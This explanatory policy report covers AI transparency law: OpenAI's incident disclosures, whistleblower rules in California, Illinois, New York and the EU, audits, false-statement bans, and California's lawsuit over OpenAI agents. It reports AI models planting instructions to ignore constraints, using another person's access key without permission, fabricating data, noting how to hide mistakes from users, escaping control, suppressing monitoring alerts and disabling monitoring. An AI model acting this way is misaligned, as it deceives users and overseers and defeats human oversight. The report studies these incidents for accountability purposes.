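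OpenAI published six reports along with the policy. In one, an unreleased model added instructions to disregard its normal constraints to summaries of its own work, and OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In another, a model looking up a county's earnings figures used someone else's access key without permission, still couldn't get the figures, and made them up. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol left itself instructions to hide mistakes from users. Based on the published facts, none of the six clearly had to be reported in California. Even the instructions to hide mistakes involved deceiving users, while SB 53 covers deceiving the developer.

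OpenAI's policy covers many events that the laws miss, and the public can read the reports. But OpenAI decides what to publish and faces no penalty under the policy for publishing nothing. The reports also can't show how common these problems are, as OpenAI acknowledges. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* says that one of the six incidents took place in October 2025, eleven months before OpenAI reported it, and that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot AI had also reported similar incidents months late.

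ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to combine several cases or put them in a system card. OpenAI says it wants to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators, and is working on ways to report incidents to the US government.

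## How are employees who report safety problems protected?

For the disclosures described so far, the company decides what to write, and often must first recognise that it has something to report. Whistleblower protection counts as transparency because it lets employees pass on information that the company hasn't chosen to release. For example, an OpenAI team noticed some of its agents' unauthorised communication in late May 2026, but the public didn't hear about it until August.

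Whistleblowers also make the other disclosure rules easier to enforce, because they can report violations that outsiders usually can't detect. For example, if a company skips a safety test it had promised to run, the employee who was supposed to run it would know.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

The campaign to protect AI whistleblowers grew out of a 2024 dispute at OpenAI. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving the company, refused to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after the press covered the dispute.

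That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence." They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns. They also said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help, because those laws protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared weren't illegal yet.

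California's SB 53 began partly as an answer to these complaints. The February 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing project called CalCompute. Legislators later added the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports.

### What California protects

California already protected any employee who reported a suspected violation of the law to a government agency or a superior. SB 53 extends protection to reports of dangers that may be legal, but only for "covered employees". Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines these as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

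It is unclear how many employees this includes. This part of the law counts unauthorized access to model weights as a critical safety incident even if it causes only property loss, unlike the rules on reporting incidents to the state. The Institute for Law & AI points out that anyone working on information security might therefore qualify. On a narrower reading, only safety team members who deal with catastrophic risks would. The institute thinks most employees whose work relates to AI safety are probably covered, but a court may have to decide.

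The main provision, which FindLaw reproduces, protects a covered employee who has "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated SB 53's disclosure rules or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee doesn't have to be right, but the catastrophic-risk standard is still hard to meet. An engineer who expects an accident to kill 20 people doesn't meet it, and one who expects hundreds of deaths in separate incidents may not either. The institute worries that employees will keep quiet because they can't estimate the harm.

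A covered employee can take the information to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over them, or another covered employee with the power to investigate or fix the problem. The law doesn't explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even in an emergency, and "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. The Attorney General also has no clear mandate to intervene if the danger doesn't break any law, so a protected report may lead to no action.

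SB 53 also prohibits contracts and policies that prevent these disclosures, so a developer can't use a contract to stop a covered employee from telling the Attorney General about a catastrophic risk. This solves only part of the problem Kokotajlo faced, because he wanted to be free to warn the public. SB 53 doesn't prohibit a promise never to criticise the company publicly, as long as the official routes stay open.

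### The anonymous channel and the right to sue

Large developers must give covered employees a "reasonable" way to report dangers and violations anonymously inside the company. The company must update the employee who made the report every month on its investigation. Every quarter, it must also share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any who are accused in the report. The board should therefore hear about a serious warning even if middle managers want to withhold it.

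SB 53 doesn't define what makes the anonymous reporting channel "reasonable", so a company could have its own lawyers run it. The law also doesn't explicitly bar the company from trying to identify who made a report, which may not be hard if few people can use the channel. Employees need only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but they must have reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported worry could therefore lose their anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company retaliates.

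If a company does retaliate, the employee can sue. The employee must show that the disclosure was more likely than not a contributing factor in the retaliation, such as a dismissal. The company must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. Shifting the burden of proof helps employees because companies rarely write down that they fired someone for complaining. A court can also order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees.

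The state's penalty is much weaker, at up to $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in about ten minutes, so the employee's lawsuit is probably the more serious deterrent.

### An engineer, a programmer and a contractor

Suppose a large developer in California finds in testing that a model can take over the controls of a simulated power grid without human help. Managers decide to let the model use the internet unsupervised inside the company. Three people who have seen the results think the model could cause a blackout that kills hundreds. The company's framework doesn't restrict internet access, so the decision doesn't break any law.

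An engineer whose job is to assess safety risks is a covered employee, so she can write to the Attorney General, and the company can't legally fire her for it.

Another employee is a programmer who works on the company's phone app and saw the results in a meeting. He probably isn't a "covered employee", so SB 53 wouldn't protect him if he reported the danger. If the framework had promised that no model with this ability would get unsupervised internet access, he could report the broken promise as a violation of the law, and California's general whistleblower rules would protect him.

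The third person ran the test but works for an outside evaluation firm. If she reported the danger, the developer could then end the firm's contract, and neither SB 53 nor California's general law would protect her. A contractor who had worked full-time for the developer for years might persuade a court that she counted as an employee, but an outside tester would have a much weaker case.

### The objection that most staff are uncovered

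Critics object that the law leaves out most of a developer's workforce, including people who might notice a danger by accident. The institute's analysis contains two replies. One is that covered employees are best placed to judge these risks, so their reports will be better informed. The other is that every employee can report a violation of SB 53, including a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, a failure to report a critical safety incident, or a broken commitment in a framework.

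The reply about violations works well when a company has made specific promises, but employees have much less to report when its framework is vague. The reply also doesn't address dangers that are still legal, which the signatories of the 2024 letter were most worried about.

Neither reply addresses contractors. The institute notes that developers often rely on them for safety evaluations and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), so excluding them affects some of the people most likely to see a problem first. According to the California Assembly analysis, legislators amended the bill to remove contractors from its protections.

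### Illinois and New York

The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538*, the final text of the state's AI law, copies most of California's whistleblower section, including the definition of covered employees. The Illinois section takes effect on January 1, 2027. The two states' provisions for an anonymous channel, with monthly updates and quarterly summaries, are almost identical, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents Illinois's as going beyond California's approach. Illinois's main addition is to let covered employees also report to the state's emergency management agency.

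Illinois left out California's clauses on legal fees, the burden of proof and court orders. The AI law creates no private right to sue, and retaliation isn't among the violations that carry civil penalties.

An employee would instead rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act, which is broader in most respects. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 103-0867*, in force since 2025, protects employees who tell the government or a supervisor about an activity they believe in good faith poses a "substantial and specific danger to employees, public health, or safety", with no minimum number of deaths. It also treats contract workers as employees unless they meet all three conditions: they are free of the employer's control, work outside its usual business or premises, and have an independent trade. Some contractors whom California excludes would therefore qualify. An employee who wins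 can get their job back, with back pay, legal costs, up to $10,000 in damages and a further $10,000 penalty.

The Illinois AI law also amends this general act to protect any employee who, in good faith, reports or threatens to report a violation of the AI law.

The text of New York's amended RAISE Act, from the New York State Senate (2026), contains no whistleblower protections, although AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* lists employee protections among the law's provisions. The confusion may come from the original bill, which had them. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that an earlier amendment removed them.

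New York's general whistleblower law still protects employees there, because the RAISE Act leaves rights under other laws intact. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the general law covers contractors and reports of significant harm to even one person. An engineer who fears an accident that would kill ten people may therefore have better protection under the general laws of New York or Illinois than under California's AI-specific law. However, OpenAI and Anthropic are both headquartered in San Francisco, so California's narrower rules probably matter to more of the people working on these risks.

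### The European Union

Article 87 of the EU's AI Act applies the Union's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of violations of the act. The directive protects current and former employees, job applicants, self-employed contractors, people who work for suppliers, and family members who might suffer retaliation at work. SB 53 doesn't cover family members, which the Institute for Law & AI considers a real deterrent to reporting in the San Francisco area, where spouses often both work in AI. The directive also protects people who go public in some cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

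The report has to concern a breach of EU law, while California's rule also covers dangers that break no law. But Article 55 requires developers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, so ignoring a serious danger from a released model may itself be a breach. The contract tester from the example could probably report it if she worked in Europe.

The EU's AI Office opened its whistleblower channel in November 2025. People can report problems and answer officials' follow-up questions anonymously. An engineer in San Francisco could use it too, but she might struggle to get protection for her job, because the EU whistleblower directive works through the national laws of EU countries.

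### Have whistleblowers used these channels?

No report made through any of these channels seems to have become public. People may well have used them, but an anonymous internal report might never leave the company, and an authority can keep a complaint confidential. SB 53 requires California's Attorney General to publish anonymised information about covered employees' reports every year from January 2027.

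Sayidali and colleagues report that in the closest recent case, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to those concerns and attributed it to sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. California's SB 53 had just come into force, but it probably would not have protected her, because a danger to children using a chatbot isn't a catastrophic risk as the state defines it. To be protected, she would have needed to report a violation of some law.

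### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No U.S. federal law specifically protects private-sector employees who report AI dangers. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protects federal employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health or safety. Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* on May 15, 2025, with co-sponsors from both parties, to give AI workers similar protection.

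Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) says the federal whistleblower bill would cover current and former employees and independent contractors. They could report security lapses that might let someone steal AI technology, violations of federal law, and a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger. A reasonable belief would be enough, and there would be no threshold of 50 deaths. Legisletter's *S. 1792* adds that they could go to Congress, the Justice Department or their boss, and that a worker who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay.

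Sayidali and colleagues call the AI Whistleblower Protection Act the strongest proposal so far, but argue that it doesn't address every pressure that keeps AI employees quiet. Twenty-two groups sent a letter supporting the bill to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Chuck Grassley's office. A House draft from Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would also create whistleblower protections as part of a broader federal framework, Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports.

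Despite this support, the bill has made little progress. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. But on July 14 the Senate voted against starting debate on the defence bill, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The reasons were unrelated to AI. In late September Grassley tried to pass the whistleblower bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block. It was still pending in early November.

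## Who checks what developers say, and what happens if it is false?

A company could publish everything the state laws require and still mislead its readers. In California and New York, nobody outside the company has to compare its documents with its records. Illinois will require a yearly audit from 2028. All three states ban certain false statements and let their attorneys general seek penalties. California's ban has been in force since January 2026, but no penalty under it seems to have become public.

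### Four strengths of check

Under the weakest arrangement, nobody checks what a company publishes, and the company risks only embarrassment if it is untrue. A ban on false statements lets the state punish a company for lying, but nobody routinely looks for lies. Compliance audits and adequacy assessments are stronger checks. An audit covers only whether the company followed its framework, while an assessment covers whether the framework and safeguards are good enough.

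Suppose a developer makes three promises about biological weapons in its framework. Staff will ask each new model 50 test questions. If the model gets more than 45 right, the company will add a filter that blocks at least half of a set of dangerous requests. The head of safety will then sign off on the release. The model gets 47 right, the filter blocks 60% of the requests, and the head of safety signs off.

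The company's filter lets through 40% of dangerous biology requests. With no check, the company could announce that the filter stops nearly all of them. A ban on false statements would make that announcement risky, but the company could still write that it had "added a filter for dangerous biology requests". A compliance auditor would pass the company after finding the test results, the filter and the signature. But if each attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, someone who tried three different wordings would get an answer 78% of the time, so an adequacy assessor would probably tell the company not to release the model.

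A more careful company could do worse in the compliance audit than a less careful one. If it promised to block 99% of the requests and blocked only 97%, it would break its own framework, even though its filter let through far fewer requests than the less careful company's. Companies therefore have a reason to promise less than they expect to achieve.

Scott Wisor, policy director of the advocacy group Secure AI, helped shape the Illinois law and acknowledges this gap. In a Capitol News Illinois story, he said that a company could do everything in its framework, and have an evaluator confirm it, while its model was "still a risky thing to have out in the world". He wants outsiders to assess a model's risks and judge when it is ready for release, which no state requires. The European Union comes closest, because its AI Office can question a company's criteria for acceptable risk and evaluate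 the model.

### What counts as a false statement

The section of California's code that sets out SB 53's disclosure duties also bans two kinds of false or misleading statements. No frontier developer, large or small, may make a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not make such a statement about whether it has carried out or complied with its framework. New York and Illinois use nearly identical wording.

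The bans aren't limited to the documents the law requires, so they could apply to a blog post, an interview or an executive's testimony. They also cover "misleading" statements, and a company can mislead people without writing anything untrue. If a developer reported that its model had failed a hacking test but didn't mention that it had passed three harder ones, a court might well find the report misleading.

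But the bans cover only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework. Prosecutors would have to use another law against a company that lied about how its chatbot treats children. General praise such as "our safeguards are robust" is also hard to prove false because it could mean almost anything, whereas someone can check a claim like "our safeguards reduced successful attacks by 95%" against test results.

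A statement is exempt if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. Suppose a company says its model can't help anyone build a weapon, and researchers later discover a flaw in the standard test that everyone had missed. The exception should protect the company. If its executives sincerely believed the claim but had never ordered a test, they acted in good faith, but their statement probably wasn't reasonable. If they knew a test had contradicted the claim, the statement would meet neither condition.

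Some protection of this kind is sensible, because developers have to make judgements from uncertain tests, and a rule that punished every mistake would encourage them to say nothing. But most of the evidence of what a company knew is inside the company, so an outsider usually can't tell an honest mistake from a lie without a whistleblower, an audit or a subpoena.

The exception applies only to statements. A large developer that accidentally breaks a promise in its framework still violates SB 53, although the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

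### What a violation costs

The penalties in the table come from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the texts of the New York State Senate and the Illinois General Assembly.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
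| Who can seek the penalty | Attorney General only | Attorney General | Attorney General only |
| Who can be penalised | Large developers | Large developers | Large developers |
| Penalty for skipping an audit | None, because there is no audit duty | None, because there is no audit duty | Same maximums as above |

In all three states, the penalties apply to a large developer that fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited false statement, fails to report a critical safety incident, or does not follow its own framework.

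The version of the RAISE Act that New York's governor signed in 2025 allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment cut those maximums to $1 million and $3 million. Illinois's emergency management agency can also fine a company $1,000 for each day it fails to file its registration or to correct false information in it.

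These sums are small for the companies that would pay them. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. A company could face many penalties at once, but the laws don't explain how to count violations, so repeating one false sentence in ten documents might count as one violation or ten.

Private citizens can't sue under the New York and Illinois acts, and only the Attorney General can seek SB 53's penalties. A watchdog group that finds a violation can therefore do little more than publish its evidence and hope a prosecutor acts on it.

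### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, about a month after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework, and therefore SB 53, by releasing the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI had treated the model as its first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity under the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards at that level against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer or hiding its abilities. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards.

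OpenAI told Fortune that it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. GPT-5.3-Codex, it said, had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had clarified it in the model's system card.

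The Midas Project had a fair complaint, because an earlier promise doesn't constrain a company much if the company can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of release. But OpenAI may have intended its reading from the start, and a court would probably hesitate to penalise a company for breaking a rule with two plausible meanings. If OpenAI did break the framework, the good-faith exception wouldn't excuse the breach, though it might protect the company's statements that it had complied.

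The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no penalty or lawsuit over the release seems to have followed. OpenAI has since published a separate compliance document for California. Anyone making a similar allegation today would probably have to point to a broken promise in that document rather than in the Preparedness Framework.

### Illinois's annual audit

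Illinois's law would require an independent auditor to examine a dispute like this. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification. The audits begin in 2028. If a company becomes a large developer after that, its duty to hire an auditor starts 90 days later.

The act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but can't make the fee depend on the result. An auditor that hopes to be rehired still has a reason to avoid upsetting its client, and the act doesn't require developers to change auditors after a set number of years. It also doesn't define "financial interest", so it's unclear whether a firm that earns money from testing a developer's models could also audit it.

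The auditor must have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. It can see all the materials it reasonably needs, but the developer can make it read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. These restrictions protect secrets such as model weights and details of safeguards, but they could also make it hard for the auditor to compare documents or ask an outside specialist about a puzzling result.

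The audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that sets the rules for frameworks, transparency reports and summaries of internal risk, and that bans false statements. If a company publicly claimed that its filter blocked 99% of dangerous requests but its records showed 60%, the auditor should report the discrepancy even if the framework promised only 50%. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a different section, so the auditor would consider it only where the company's framework deals with incidents.

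In its report, the auditor must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The auditor must also disclose its methods and any conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report.

The company redacts the report before publishing it and sending it to the state. National Law Review (2026) writes that the state receives full reports, but the act requires the company to send only the redacted copy, and officials who ask for access also get a redacted version. The company must keep the unredacted original while a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward, so the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit.

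An unfavorable audit doesn't automatically lead to a penalty. The Attorney General would still have to sue over the underlying violation, but could start from a signed account of what went wrong. California's Attorney General had no such account when the Midas Project made its allegation.

New York has no equivalent to the Illinois audit requirement. The Capitol News Illinois story on WTOP says New York requires a single independent audit when a developer first reaches a certain size, but neither the transparency duties nor the penalty clause in the amended act mentions one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) also concludes that the Illinois audit has no counterpart in California or New York. New York's regulator can write rules and consider extra reporting duties, but it's unclear whether it could use that power to require audits.

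### Can an auditor judge compliance objectively?

TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected to the audit while the bill was before the Illinois legislature. Its representative, Ninia Linero, told a committee on May 20 that the state would be requiring private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, certifications or clear regulatory guardrails.

The reply is that a compliance auditor mostly checks facts on record, such as whether staff asked the model 50 questions, whether the filter blocked at least half the requests and whether the head of safety signed. The auditor doesn't have to decide how much risk society should accept, which is the most subjective question and the one the act leaves out.

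This answers TechNet only when the framework is specific. An auditor of GPT-5.3-Codex would have had to choose between OpenAI's and the Midas Project's readings of an ambiguous sentence, and two competent auditors might have chosen differently. Phrases in the act, such as "substantially complied" and "material deviations", also require judgement. The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" but doesn't specify which ones apply to AI safety, where the tests are still changing.

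Financial auditors also make judgements, so some subjectivity is a better reason to write audit standards than to have no audit. Perhaps the federal government could license the firms that apply those standards. Companies can also reduce the subjectivity by writing clearer frameworks. TechNet's objection would be much stronger against an adequacy assessment, since the assessor would have to decide what level of safety is enough.

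### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in September 2026 into the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and subpoenaed OpenAI in October. In a press release about the subpoena, Bonta named two chatbot laws that his office was ready to enforce once they took effect, but didn't mention SB 53.

Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes it as the first lawsuit by a state over the cyberattacks. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition law and a section of its civil code on public nuisance, but not SB 53.

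California's complaint accuses OpenAI of testing dangerous models in a flawed environment and ignoring signs that agents had escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI told the public it monitored its models and tested them securely, but did not follow its own internal policies. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) notes that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks.

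The unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state could still argue that OpenAI broke it by violating SB 53. The alleged misleading assurances and broken policies resemble violations that SB 53 can penalise. But the state can win on either claim without proving that OpenAI violated SB 53.

The older laws fit the state's case better. SB 53 doesn't prohibit unsafe testing. It would apply if OpenAI had broken a promise in its published framework, misled people about catastrophic risk or failed to report a critical safety incident, and each would be open to dispute. OpenAI didn't have to report any of the 80 losses of control on that ground alone unless it caused a death or an injury. The unfair competition law, by contrast, doesn't require the state to link a misleading statement to a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

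The remedies differ too. SB 53's enforcement clause provides only for civil penalties. In this lawsuit the state also wants court orders that would change how OpenAI tests its models and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The state requests a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, each defendant would owe $200,000, less than the maximum for one violation of SB 53. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misled customer instead.

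OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. The company said it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem and would keep working with the Attorney General's office. The complaint alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. No court has ruled on these claims.

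Some of the state's evidence comes from OpenAI's own publications. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, as well as its later research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. Wan and colleagues had suggested that the reason companies publish few risk results is that somebody might use them in a lawsuit. The California case gives OpenAI's competitors a prominent example.

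## What is disclosure expected to achieve, and does it?

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies partly on what OpenAI published about itself. Supporters of disclosure hope for several other results, and each depends on particular people reading the information and acting on it.

### Five things supporters hope for

The developer in the earlier example, whose filter blocks only 60% of dangerous biology requests, shows what has to happen in each case.

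Some supporters expect disclosure to create pressure from the public and customers. For example, the developer publishes the 60% figure, reporters notice that a rival's filter blocks 95%, business customers threaten to leave, and the developer improves its filter. Bommasani and colleagues call this a "race to the top". It works only if companies publish numbers measured in the same way and customers can switch to a model that is about as good. If a company says only that it "added a filter", nobody can compare that filter with a rival's.

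Others want disclosure to give the government early warning. If someone gets past a model's safeguards, the developer would tell officials within days, so that officials can alert the police or other developers before anyone is hurt. Other developers need to know because a trick that defeats one model's safeguards often works on others. The reports don't need to be public, but they need to be quick and detailed and to cover near misses, and the government needs enough staff who can understand them.

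Disclosure could also provide evidence for later standards. Nobody can say with much confidence today what share of dangerous requests a filter should have to block. If every developer reported the share its filter blocked and the times it failed, in a common format for several years, legislators could use those reports to set a minimum instead of guessing.

Holding a company to its word requires a specific written promise and a compliance auditor who can check it against the company's records. For this purpose, the auditor's access to those records matters more than what the public can read.

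Finally, disclosure can head off stricter rules. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law feel less need to pass a tougher one, so a company may accept disclosure to avoid stricter requirements, even if its safeguards never improve. Almost any form of disclosure serves this purpose, including a vague one. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Newsom vetoed it. SB 53 followed a year later, and the California Assembly analysis describes it as "much narrower" and "very light-touch".

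Someone who hopes the evidence will lead to stricter rules can therefore support the same disclosure law as someone who hopes the law will make stricter rules unnecessary.

### Where the purposes conflict

The best-known conflict is over confidential detail, which customers need to compare filters but which can also help attackers. Bommasani and colleagues propose publishing general facts about risks, telling the companies that can fix a specific flaw about it before telling anyone else, and giving sensitive commercial information to the government. They also think people exaggerate the conflict, because AI companies currently disclose so little that they could disclose much more with almost no harm to security or trade secrets, starting with facts their competitors already know.

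Early warning is harder to combine with punishment, because a company that expects a penalty for its mistakes has a reason to report fewer of them. American aviation deals with this by having NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, collect confidential safety reports for the agency that does. Bommasani and colleagues warn that reporting rates can be low even when the law requires reports, as with adverse reactions to vaccines. They expect reporting to work best for dangers that companies and regulators both want to fix. Those dangers probably include theft of a model's weights, but not an embarrassing lapse in a company's own monitoring.

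Disclosure requirements also face a constitutional difficulty in the United States because they force companies to speak. Courts are more likely to uphold them if the information is "purely factual and uncontroversial" than if it is "highly subjective". A state could probably require the developer to publish the 60% figure, but it might have more trouble requiring the developer to say whether 60% is enough, which is what most readers want to know.

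### The case for disclosure with verification

Bommasani and colleagues summarize their advice to California as "trust but verify". Developers know their models best, so the state should use their knowledge, but somebody independent should check what they say.

Their main evidence comes from tobacco and oil. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in 1954 they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. When federal regulation came in 1966, they lobbied for a one-line warning on the packet that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", and fought stronger warnings, such as a skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The full story came out through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies signed a settlement that cost tobacco companies an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over its first 25 years.

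Oil companies also knew more than they admitted. Exxon's scientists predicted global warming fairly accurately, while the company called such projections speculative. In 1980 the American Petroleum Institute published an optimistic booklet on fossil fuels, six months after an engineer warned its task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt".

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that a duty to disclose would have helped in both cases but not been enough, because a company can publish a true statement and still spread doubt about it. They therefore want outside evaluators, whom they consider more numerous, more varied and more independent than a developer's own staff. Evaluators would need legal protection, since companies' terms of service often prohibit the research they do. More than 350 researchers and advocates asked for this protection, known as a safe harbor,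 in March 2024.

The group says it isn't suggesting that AI companies have the same motives as tobacco companies. The cases show that companies sometimes hide what they know, and that outsiders can take decades to find out. They are weaker evidence that disclosure would have changed the outcome, because nobody tried it early enough. Bommasani and colleagues also describe three policies that worked well: pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, which save about 8,900 American lives a year. But all three restrict what companies may sell or build, and none works mainly through disclosure.

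SB 53 follows the group's advice on trust more closely than its advice on verification. Legislators dropped a requirement for independent audits that would have begun in 2030, according to the California Assembly analysis, and the law has no safe harbor for outside researchers. Illinois's audit requirement is closer to what the group recommended.

### When disclosure has worked elsewhere

*Full Disclosure* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2007), the broadest study of such policies, examined 18 American and international disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, company accounts and school report cards. It found that such policies often failed or made things worse. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was for.

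In their account, a policy succeeds when readers change what they do and the discloser changes its behavior in response. The American Prospect's *Sunlight Solution*, a review of the book, lists some of the conditions for success. A lack of information must be a substantial cause of the problem, people must be able to agree on how to measure performance, and readers must have the will and ability to make better choices.

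Restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County seem to meet all of these conditions. *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) opens with them. Since 1998, restaurants there have had to display a letter grade from the health inspector, so a diner who sees a C can go to another restaurant. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie estimated in 2003 that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food-borne illness by 20%, and the result became a standard example of successful disclosure.

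The best-known figure for the effect of restaurant hygiene grades on health is probably wrong. In 2019 Daniel Ho and two colleagues repeated the analysis with better data and found that a very large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterwards anyway. Nearby counties that hadn't changed their grading showed the same improvement. The grades may still have made some kitchens cleaner.

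Even if the grades worked, frontier AI lacks most of the conditions that made them promising. AI developers write their own reports instead of being graded by an inspector. There is no agreed scale for catastrophic risk, and customers have only a few leading models to choose from. People killed in an attack with an AI-designed weapon may never have used the model, so they could not have protected themselves by choosing another. Bengio and colleagues treat this as a market failure, since companies have too little reason to prevent harms that fall on other people.

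Nutrition labels, often proposed as a model for AI, are the clearest quantified example of disclosure failing. Almost every product had a label, but hardly anyone checked whether it was accurate. Shen and colleagues report that when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tested random samples in 1994, 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, then stopped using random sampling to check them. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels.

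Weak enforcement also has a political cause. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Political Economy of Transparency* that the benefits of disclosure are spread thinly over people who rarely organize to defend it, while companies that must disclose may see it as a threat to their reputation or markets.

### Two broader objections

The strongest general case against these policies is Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider's *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, which argues that most people neither understand nor use the information that the law makes companies give them. For example, Shen and colleagues cite 50 different disclosure forms for federal home loans, and these overwhelm borrowers without stopping predatory lending. Ben-Shahar and Schneider also think lawmakers keep choosing disclosure because it looks cheap and provokes little opposition, which may explain some of its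 popularity in AI policy.

Their argument seriously weakens the hope that ordinary customers will read a 200-page system card and switch models. It matters less for the other purposes of disclosure, which need only a few expert readers. Mowshowitz read Anthropic's cards closely enough to dispute individual thresholds, and the Midas Project compared OpenAI's framework with the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. But experts who find a problem may not be able to make the company fix it.

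Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford (2018) raise a different objection in *Seeing without Knowing*: people who call for transparency often assume that anyone who can see inside a system will understand it. Even the developers of an AI model can see inside it without understanding it. Bengio and colleagues note that researchers often can't trace how a particular input led to a particular output. An official given all of a model's billions of parameters couldn't tell from them whether the model would help someone make a weapon. The official would learn more by testing the model, although models may behave differently when an input looks like a test. Finding out who approved the model's release and why would also help.

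### Three fallacies in rules on training data

Shen and colleagues apply this research to laws on AI training data, including California's AB 2013. They describe three mistaken assumptions.

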